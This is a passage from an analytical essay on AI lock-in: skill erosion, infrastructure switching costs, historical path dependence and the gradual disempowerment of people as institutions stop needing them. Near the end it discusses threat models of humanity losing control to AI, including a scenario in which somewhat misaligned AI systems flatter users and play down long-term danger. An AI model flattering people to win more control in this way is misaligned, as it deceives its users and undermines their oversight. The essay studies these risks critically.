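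If people reconsider once a week, the critical period of 16 units is about four months, but this is only an illustration, and the length depends on the skill. Frigerio and colleagues cite research suggesting that unused cognitive skills halve over weeks to months. If a skill halves in three months and people reconsider about every 26 days, the 16 units last about 14 months. If skill erodes at a quarter of the usual rate, people have even longer, because the advantage has to last about 37 units instead of 16.

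A supplier could exploit this by keeping its price low for long enough and then raising it. A period of cheap investment or a price war between suppliers would have the same effect without anyone planning it. The electrician whose subscription triples is in this position, because she compares the higher price with what she can do without the subscription today, not with what she could do when she signed up.

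### A related model

Frigerio and colleagues reached similar conclusions in October 2026 with a model that Lambiotte says was developed separately. They add a penalty for sameness. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and each person earns less from it, which encourages some to work without AI. A population can get stuck only if skill erosion has a stronger effect than this penalty.

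In the simplest version of their model, a population moves to AI when AI's benefit rises above about 0.925 and moves back when it falls below about 0.325. The second number is close to Lambiotte's 0.32 only by coincidence. The simple version includes the sameness penalty and assumes that people working alone are no more skilled than average, while Lambiotte's main example leaves out the penalty and doesn't make that assumption.

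Surprisingly, the model predicts that widespread AI use becomes harder to reverse if the tools produce more varied work, because standing out is no longer a reason to work alone. It also predicts that when people stick with their choices for longer, those who work alone have time to become skilled. This makes the population less likely to get stuck relying on AI, but it can also split people into a highly skilled group and a dependent one.

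### How far to trust the models

Both models assume that reliance erodes skill and that people copy those who earn more, so their agreement is no evidence that real people behave this way. Lambiotte did not fit the model to any data. The people in it are identical apart from their histories, can meet anyone in the population and never plan ahead. A manager who foresaw the cost of retraining might keep some staff in practice or pay them while they relearned. Nobody in the model does this, so going back may be harder there than in reality.

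Real skills are also unlikely to fall to zero. The Polish doctors still found adenomas at 79% of their earlier rate after up to three months with AI. Frigerio and colleagues allow for a minimum level of skill, and raising it makes returning much easier. With a sameness penalty of 0.25 and no random switching, the population returns when the benefit of AI falls below 0.25 if the minimum is zero, or below 0.75 if the minimum is 0.5.

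In Lambiotte's main version, an expert benefits no more from AI than a beginner. This assumption fits some jobs better than others. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and writing in which less skilled workers gained most from AI, but also a study of Kenyan business owners in which AI advice helped strong performers and harmed weak ones. Where expertise helps people use AI, users who lose their skill also get less from AI, which weakens the trap. In a version with a sameness penalty, history matters over a range of benefits 0.24 wide if skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work. The range narrows to 0.14 if a fifth of users' skill counts towards what they get from AI-assisted work, and to 0.05 if two-fifths does.

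The models may also understate the problem, because they treat skill only as a way to earn money without AI, while people also use skill to judge whether the AI is right. The models assume everyone can see what AI-assisted work is worth, so people would leave if its quality fell far enough. But the programmers who learned with AI trailed the others most at finding errors in code. People with that weakness could stay with a system well after its true value had dropped below the threshold, because they would still think it was doing good work.

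## Infrastructure: why an installed system becomes hard to remove

An AI system can be hard to remove even when an organisation's staff can still do the work without it. The organisation's records may be in the supplier's format, its other software may rely on the AI's output, and its customers may expect the speed the AI made possible. A system also often becomes more useful as more people and organisations adopt it, so an early lead can determine which system everyone uses.

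### How an early lead becomes permanent

Brian Arthur, whose formula Hila adapted to AI users, studied this process in the 1980s. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with simple numbers.

Users arrive one at a time, and each makes one permanent choice between two systems, A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each user who adopts a system raises its value by 0.1 for everyone who arrives later, perhaps because more people know how to repair it.

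At first, everyone picks their favourite. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, someone who prefers B will still choose A when:

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*

This happens once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on both groups choose A, so its lead can only grow.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. Eventually one system gets 21 ahead, after 441 adoptions on average. Each system starts with an even chance of winning, but if A happens to get 10 ahead, its chance rises to 74%. Even someone who knew every user's tastes couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which the users would arrive.

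Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a newcomer who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 8 to choose it, and the required subsidy rises by 0.1 with each further adoption of A. Arthur warned in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small subsidies would fail to revive the losing system, while large ones could drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

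Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more once engineers have used the best dam sites. Arthur found that such technologies tend to share a market. Two systems can also coexist if the benefits of popularity level off. The spread of AI can make it more attractive in some ways and less in others, because more users bring a supplier more revenue and more compatible tools but also compete for the same chips and electricity. Adopters in Arthur's model can never switch, whereas a firm can cancel an AI subscription. How firmly AI locks people in therefore depends on how hard it is for them to switch.

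### Keyboards and coal wagons

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines didn't have this problem, and some came with a more sensible layout. But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was taught on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

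By the 1890s, manufacturers could change a machine's keyboard cheaply, while retraining typists was getting more expensive as their numbers grew. So manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David argued that the industry had settled too early on the wrong system.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, the studies they cited showed an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most, and an ergonomics expert estimated about 10%. At either figure, retraining everyone probably wouldn't be worth the cost. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that the layout and its national variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

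Liebowitz and Margolis also made a theoretical objection. If a technology would be worth more once widely used, its owner can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later by raising the price. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Everyone in turn chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many. But if somebody owns B, they can pay the first customer slightly more than 6 to take it, the next 5.7, and so on. After 20 customers and about 63 in subsidies, B is worth as much as an unused A and needs no more subsidy. If the owner waits until A has 50 users, the subsidies come to about 207.

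This works only if the owner can tell early that B will turn out better. Puffert points out that in the historical cases people usually couldn't. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an outcome isn't a market failure if nobody could have foreseen it, or if fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth. They said in 1995 that nobody had demonstrated a case of harmful lock-in that people could profitably have fixed.

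Britain's small coal wagons may be the best candidate. According to research by the historian Peter Scott, described by Puffert, larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Yet the small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. Collieries and other firms owned many of them, the railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and replacing them saved little until most were gone. But another historian defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, and Scott didn't estimate what changing the ownership rules sooner would have cost.

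Proven cases of harmful lock-in are therefore rare, and anyone who says AI has created one should name a better alternative that is worth the cost of switching. But this debate is about wealth, and an efficient arrangement can still leave people with little effective control. If an AI system saves a firm £1 million a year and would cost £5 million to replace, keeping it may be the right decision, but the firm still can't afford to leave when the supplier changes the terms.

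### The layers of an AI deployment

An organisation may depend on one AI supplier or on AI in general, and switching suppliers costs a different amount from giving up AI altogether. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle 60,000 household claims a year. The invented figures below show how the one-off cost of leaving might be split among the parts of the system.

| Layer | Changing supplier | Giving up AI |
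|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Model | £150,000 | £0 |
| Stored memory and data | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Connected tools | £120,000 | £160,000 |
| Rewritten procedures | £50,000 | £600,000 |
| Code no employee wrote | £100,000 | £700,000 |
| Technical standards | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| **Total** | **£750,000** | **£1,850,000** |

If a person needs two hours per claim and works 1,500 hours a year, the insurer also needs 80 people to replace the AI. At £40,000 each, they would add £3.2 million a year to its costs, minus what it saves by no longer paying for the AI. Switching to another AI supplier would not add these staff costs.

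Customers who switch cloud providers pay to copy their data to the new cloud and set up security again there, and they may owe money on an unexpired contract. Most rent their computing power, so they have no chips to sell, but a firm that runs its own models may also have to rework software written for one manufacturer's chips.

Replacing the model can take a few minutes, but finding out whether the new one is safe to use takes much longer. The insurer would want to run both models on past claims, then have staff examine every case where they disagree. A new model can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that the insurer's checks weren't designed to catch. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a customer may have to retrain components built around the old model. A customer that keeps its current model still has to do some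 of this work, because the supplier can update the model and introduce errors that the customer can't reverse.

The agent's stored memory might include each customer's history, earlier conversations and notes on how the insurer treats unusual cases. Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that people become dependent when they can't reconstruct this shared history without the AI. An exported file may contain every message but leave out the summaries the agent relied on. Many systems also convert documents into lists of numbers to make them searchable by meaning. Different models usually produce incompatible numbers, so an insurer that switched models would have to convert its archive again.

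Connected tools let the agent send payments, book repairs and update records. A new supplier's agent needs the same permissions, and someone has to test what happens when a payment fails halfway through. Giving up AI is harder than switching suppliers because people need screens and forms to do what the agent did through a direct connection.

The insurer has also changed its procedures. It may have closed the claims office, promised customers an answer in ten minutes and abolished the job of the person who handled exceptions. Another AI can replace the current one with few changes, but to return the work to people, the insurer would have to redesign it as well as pay to restore skills that its staff have lost.

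Over the years, the agent may also have written hundreds of small programs, such as one that flags suspicious invoices. The insurer owns this code, but no employee knows why it works as it does. Another supplier's AI can read and adapt the code, but without AI, programmers would have to work through it line by line or replace it.

Finally, technical standards can tie an organisation to a system because others use the same one. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A shared standard makes it cheaper to change supplier, but it also gives every software company a reason to make its products work with AI agents, which makes it harder to stop using AI altogether. Suppliers also influence official standards. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson,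 2026) cites research on the EU's AI Act, which leaves technical detail to standards bodies that suppliers help to shape. If regulators or trading partners come to expect records in a form that only AI systems produce cheaply, one insurer can't change that expectation alone.

### How suppliers treat customers who can't leave

A customer who can't easily leave has less reason to look for a supplier's mistakes. In Burnat and Davidson's model of this, a supplier decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalise the supplier only if there is evidence of harm, and some of that evidence comes from the customer's monitoring.

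Monitoring benefits the customer because evidence helps it recover some of its losses, for example by demanding compensation and threatening to leave. If *δ* is the share it could recover when switching is free and *s* is the switching cost, the share it can actually recover is:

*δ* / (1 + *s*)

With *δ* at 1, the customer can recover half its losses when *s* is 1 but only a tenth when *s* is 9. The customer therefore monitors less when switching is expensive, so the regulator gets less evidence and the supplier spends less on prevention.

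In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. It falls to 37% when *s* is 9 and to 27% when *s* is 1. Setting *s* to zero in the same equations gives 21%, and making leaving impossible gives 42%. Easier switching therefore lowers the risk considerably, but about a third of the original risk remains even when switching is free. In the model, strong independent audits can remove the rest because the regulator no longer needs the customer's evidence.

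The supplier meets the same minimum documentation requirement whether or not its customers can leave, so a regulator who checked only the paperwork would miss the difference. Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to real suppliers. Their model covers a single supplier at one point in time, so it leaves out reputation, which gives a supplier that wants new customers some reason to treat its existing ones well.

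### Using AI to move software

AI can also make it easier to switch away from an installed technology. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move about 535,000 lines of it to another language, Rust, in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The AI did most of the work, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. Anthropic's coding agent began using the Rust version in June, and Sumner said "barely anyone noticed" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

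In remarks that Willison published, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded from the Bun port that programming languages used to lock people in but increasingly don't. Investors seem to have expected something similar for business software. An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, amid fears that customers would use AI to build their own replacements. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks those fears were overstated for most business applications, because running and maintaining software usually costs more over its life than writing it.

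Bun was also a favourable case, because its developers knew the program well and its automated tests could check the Rust version against the same requirements as the old one. Willison writes that the port still needed trial runs and several rounds of critical review. Klotz expects AI to do worse with old systems whose rules nobody wrote down. An insurer's claims program may contain an exception that one manager requested in 2009, and if nobody remembers it, no test will check whether the new version keeps it.

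Suppose coding agents cut the insurer's cost of moving data, tools and code by 90%. Changing supplier would then cost £372,000 instead of £750,000. The cost of giving up AI would fall only from £1.85 million to about £1.53 million, because the £700,000 for code pays for people to learn it, and they would still have to learn the ported code. The £3.2 million a year in wages wouldn't change. This resembles David's typewriter example, in which retraining typists remained expensive after converting the machines became cheap.

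Porting can also create a new dependence on the AI that does it. Anthropic, which supplied the porting tool, has owned Bun since December 2025. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that US export controls made Fable temporarily unavailable. The Rust version of Bun didn't need Fable to run, but anyone halfway through a similar port with Fable would have had to wait or find another model.

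Klotz argues that this dependence is usually weaker than dependence on a business application, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the customer keeps the code. A firm can also run a freely available model on its own machines, though it will be less capable than the best commercial ones. These options reduce a firm's dependence on any one supplier, but not its dependence on AI. If the Rust version of Bun is about as long as the original, a programmer reading 300 lines an hour would need nearly 45 working weeks to read it once. Few teams will take the time to do that if an AI can answer questions about the code, so most will probably need an AI for the next large change as well.

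Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, draws a similar conclusion for whole countries. As AI produces more software, it matters more who controls the models, computing power and knowledge needed to produce it. A country could then choose any business software it likes and still depend on a few foreign companies to build and repair it.

### What happens when the service stops

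Outages show how much people depend on a system hour to hour. Most of the largest outages of 2025 began in cloud and network services, which AI products share with much of the internet.

| Date | What failed | What stopped, at least in part | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's servers | ChatGPT and apps built on OpenAI's models | More than 10 hours |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | Gmail, Spotify and Discord | More than 7 hours |
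| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Virginia | Snapchat, Signal, some British banks and the AI search engine Perplexity | About 15 hours |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft's Azure cloud | Microsoft 365, Copilot and Alaska Airlines' check-in | More than 8 hours |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's network | ChatGPT, Claude and X | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in total |

The Scottish Parliament postponed votes on 29 October because its electronic voting system had failed, apparently as a result of the Microsoft outage. Its members still had the same right to vote. In Amazon's case, automated software had deleted the internet address of an important database service and couldn't restore it, so recovery depended on engineers who still understood the system and could correct the address by hand.

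Physical damage can take much longer to repair. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the company advised customers to move their work to other regions. This was far easier for customers who already had a copy elsewhere.

A second supplier is the usual protection, but it works poorly if both suppliers rely on the same infrastructure. Suppose each of two AI services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a shared network, both will be down together for about 44 hours. During the Cloudflare outage, a customer who switched from ChatGPT to Claude could have found both unavailable. Hopkins and colleagues warn that whole industries could stop at once if they all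 rely on the same few AI providers.

These outages are only weak evidence of lock-in to AI. Most of the services that failed would have needed a cloud provider even without AI. All the 2025 outages in the table also ended within a day, and people can tolerate a lot of disruption for 15 hours. A better measure is how long an organisation could keep working without the system, compared with how long it would need to build a replacement.

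### Could essential services become inseparable from AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that essential infrastructure and markets will eventually depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. They compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. They argue by analogy and give no data on any service that has reached that point.

The analogy fits a sudden shutdown. If the insurer lost its AI overnight and needed nine months to hire and train 80 people, as many as 45,000 claims would pile up. But if it planned its exit, it could keep the AI running while it trained them. Paying the full team alongside the AI for three months would cost about £800,000 in wages, which is expensive but far from a collapse.

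Power grids also show that people can replace parts of a system they can't switch off. Coal produced around 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. Britain replaced it with other sources and closed its last coal power station in 2024 without turning off the grid, but the country remained as dependent on electricity as before. Similarly, a country might replace every AI supplier it has and still be unable to do without AI.

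An AI system could become hard to remove if it increases the amount of work beyond what people can take back. If an insurer used AI to settle claims instantly, and customers began claiming for damage as minor as a scratched table, it might receive 600,000 claims a year and need 800 people to handle them without the AI. To remove the system, the insurer would have to discourage small claims as well as hire staff. But the fallback doesn't always have to be human. A bank can't employ people to inspect every card payment, but if its AI fraud detector failed, it could use simpler rules that block large or unusual purchases. It would miss more fraud and refuse more honest customers, but most payments would still go through.

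The prediction is most plausible when many organisations depend on AI for the same work. One insurer can hire 80 experienced people from its competitors. If 50 insurers of the same size need to stop using AI in the same year, they will need 4,000 people, and there may be few people left who have settled claims.

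## When institutions no longer need people

An insurer that has automated its claims office still needs customers, and a government that runs on software still needs taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI ended those needs too. Their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment rests on the claim that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.

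### The argument, premise by premise

In plainer words than the paper's, the argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and also because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate choices lose force as well.
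4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the link between how much institutions need people and how much say people have in what institutions do. Suppose a city council cuts its bus drivers' pensions. The drivers can vote against the council in three years, or they can strike tomorrow. If the buses drive themselves, the former drivers can still vote, but they have no work to withhold between elections, and their union has fewer members to campaign with.

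The fourth premise applies to firms as well as governments. A company that sells something harmful may struggle to recruit, and its employees can resign or talk to journalists. If it could use capable AI systems instead of people, it would lose less by behaving badly.

The first premise is modest, since Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that today's institutions are just, but some political scientists would still dispute it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had little independent influence after accounting for what economic elites and interest groups wanted. Critics reply that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most policies. If Gilens and Page are right, votes already do little to make institutions serve ordinary people, so it would matter more if institutions also stopped needing them.

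### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American output and pay for work at about 60% of income. People earn most of their money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply those things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. The researchers think AI could take over those other tasks too, in which case money would no longer go mainly to workers.

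In a hypothetical society of 100 people, total income is 100 units a year. Wages account for 60 units, shared equally among all 100 people, and the other 40 go to the ten people who own all the capital. The 90 people without capital get 54 units, so if everyone spends their income, just over half of all spending reflects what those 90 want. AI then triples total income to 300 units but cuts wages to a tenth of that total, or 30 units. The 90 now get 27 units, half their previous income, and firms get 91% of their revenue from the other ten people.

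A 10% tax on capital income would give the 90 their old 54 units back, but they would still account for only 18% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may live as well as before, or better, while firms respond less to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

In this example, power moves to ten people, not to machines. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that owners may not control what they own, because AI systems would make more and more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, too quickly and on too large a scale for owners to follow.

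### What the labour figures show

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American income as stable for over a century, but other measures have moved more. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for businesses outside farming, the share stayed above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. It fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

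Much of the fall in labour's share came between 2000 and the early 2010s, before AI could do much office work. Economists still disagree about how much of it is due to globalisation, weaker unions, the market power of large firms and the way statisticians count the earnings of the self-employed. At a rate of about eight points every 25 years, labour's share would take well over a century to reach zero, so the hypothesis depends on AI making it fall much faster.

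Wages might give little warning of such a break. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete.

### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose a government can spend £10 billion on schools that will add £40 billion to their pupils' lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30% it gets £12 billion back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue would build them. If AI does most skilled work and the same schools add only £10 billion to earnings, the government gets back £3 billion. It will then build them only if voters insist, or if it cares about its citizens for reasons other than revenue.

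Historical research gives this argument some support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why rulers agreed to share power. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars, when rulers needed large armies and had to raise taxes to pay for them. Industrial employers also came to depend on educated workers. The paper finds less support for the idea that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens, since gun ownership and democracy are only weakly correlated across countries.

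These pressures often came together, so their effects are hard to separate. Democracies may also last for different reasons than those that first led rulers to share power. A study von Knebel cites found that GDP per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic, which would give even a selfish elite some reason to keep elections.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tested the link between taxation and political voice more directly, through an experiment in a large Congolese city. Weigel studied 356 neighbourhoods, some of which the government had chosen at random for its first serious attempt to collect property tax. In those neighbourhoods 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents there also became about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Being asked for money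 apparently made people demand more of a say, even though most of them didn't pay. However, Weigel studied a weak state that was beginning to tax, which doesn't show that people in a strong state would disengage if it stopped taxing them.

Governments also depend on the people who enforce their orders. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a totalitarian state must keep enough of them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons would end this dependence and let a government stop a protest before it grew.

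*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people largely through threats and appeals to loyalty and sacrifice, neither of which works on AI. Hackers could turn a regime's systems against it, and automation would leave it with more unemployed and angry citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could rely on an automated army. It is less reassuring for citizens, because a ruler can lose control of such an army without anyone else gaining it.

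### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already need their citizens less than others do. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a precedent, because a government with such income has less reason to listen to the public and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

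Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much oil harms democracy. Ross (2015) reviewed a field of hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had found no evidence that depending on natural resources undermined democracy or kept authoritarian governments in power. They followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, whereas much of the earlier research compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones, which differ in many other ways.

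Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. On their account, oil blocks democracy only once the government gets the money, and governments in developing countries gained control of oil income from foreign companies during the 1970s.

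Later work has not settled the matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a resource curse if they ignored the democratic institutions countries already had. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they report that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. Even Ross, who believes in the curse, acknowledges in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018) that researchers disagree considerably about how it works.

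The evidence on oil therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues need. Independent income from oil seems to help existing autocrats stay in power, but the evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies is much weaker. The effect may also wear off, because countries have tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked.

AI profits are also easier to move than oil profits, because an oil field stays where it is while an AI company can book its income abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which the most durable gains from AI leave the country as licence fees to foreign owners. In this model, taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss these fees, and only a levy in the customers' country reaches them.

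*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy that automation makes 12% larger while moving income from wages to capital, which many governments tax more lightly. The paper concludes that governments will probably have to collect a larger share of output in tax, charge for services, or spend a smaller share of output on them. If foreign investors own all the added capital, budgets come under pressure even when services don't expand. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the strain if AI puts people out of work.

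A country that can't tax AI profits runs short of money and still needs its taxpayers, so it doesn't become a rentier state. The comparison with oil fits better for countries that host the largest AI companies or learn to tax them, as oil producers learned to tax oil companies in the 1970s. Taxing AI profits could fix these countries' budgets but also free their governments from depending on citizens for revenue. The comparison may even understate the danger there, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, and states with advanced AI might not.

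### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Until now, an idea could survive only if people repeated it. Harmful ideas have often spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, an idea could thrive without benefiting people.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and Sydney was spread mostly by people, so the example shows only that a pattern can also persist because machines reproduce it easily.

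*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, culture could drift away from those values even while people still put their names on the work.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. It also asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence is more mixed. Around the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic feed. After three months, their political attitudes had barely changed. Longer exposure might have larger effects, and so might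 chatbots that can argue with users.

Davidson doubts that people would lose control of culture as long as they have most of the money, since producers have to please whoever pays. Davidson also argues that people who consume harmful material will visibly do worse, and that others will copy those who are thriving. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that culture forms people's tastes, so whoever supplies most of it also shapes demand.

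In the forum debate over Davidson's objections, one commenter compared AI that might charm people into giving up power to Voltaire. The court of Louis XVI read him, though his ideas threatened it, because few writers on the king's side were as witty. But the commenter thought the comparison might fail, because wit was scarce then and AI could make it abundant. Groups with 1% of the funding might produce content about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could then choose what they found more appealing.

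### How one loss can lead to another

If firms stop serving most people, voters can ask the government to tax the firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state. In the society of 100 people, the 10% tax restored the income of the 90 who own no capital, but half of that income then came from the government. Restoring their old 54% share of spending would take a 50% tax on capital income, and 135 of their 162 units of income, or 83%, would then come from the government.

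People would regain their influence as customers by depending on the government for most of their income. Today the government needs their taxes, which gives them some leverage over it. Once they depended on it for income, it could threaten to cut their payments.

Pensioners show that people can depend on the state without being politically weak. Many live mainly on a state pension, and politicians treat them with great care because they vote in large numbers. However, the government still needs taxes from workers, who expect to draw pensions themselves. Nobody has seen how a government treats people when almost all of them depend on it.

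Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content could also decide what they are allowed to see. More direct democracy would give people more control over the government, but it would also give more influence to whatever had shaped their opinions. Companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, both of which tobacco companies funded for decades.

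The connections between the economy, the state and culture could also help people recover. A healthy state can break up a monopoly, and an angry public can replace a government. Kulveit and colleagues show how harm could spread through these connections, but they don't measure whether it would spread faster than people could repair it.

### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly faults the hypothesis for ignoring such repairs. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

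Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the US, and China's government has tighter control over companies, so people seem unlikely to lose control uniformly across the world. Fear of powerful AI could also provoke a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". That upheaval could prevent the forecast from coming true.

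This is a serious objection to any account in which nobody notices the change. But resistance needs leverage as well as awareness. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. American film and television writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use, but the studios still needed them. A strike would threaten the studios much less once AI could write the scripts. People therefore have the most leverage early on, before much evidence of harm has accumulated.

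The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička concedes that governments may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that people could still lose control permanently. The decline might even be gradual for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

### Loyal advisers and owners of capital

AI might also warn leaders that they are about to lose control. Davidson points out that a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If developers have learned to make AI reliably honest and obedient, each of these people can have a brilliant AI adviser that gives this warning. They are few enough to negotiate and will deal with one another repeatedly, so they should be able to cooperate. Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but calls that a concentration of power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about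 ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that the important AI systems will serve institutions, whoever is nominally in charge of them. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. Davidson's side has a good answer to this analogy, which is that people could see kings losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and later monarchs gave up powers with that example in mind.

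A warning may also leave people's incentives unchanged. The two firms in the earlier game know they would be better off if both kept their checks, but both drop them. Leaders who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains and verify that nobody is cheating. AI could help them do both, but it would also help those who want to cheat.

People may not want the truth either. Trying to make the strongest case that gradual disempowerment is a risk, Davidson describes a world in which most people buy AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. These people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, though it assumes the AI systems are somewhat misaligned.

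Owning capital offers another kind of protection. People who own shares don't need wages, and they could use AI to invest as skilfully as anyone else. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. As a counterexample, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning capital protects people only if they own the kind that grows. Ordinary savers had no direct way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic during years when those companies grew very rapidly.

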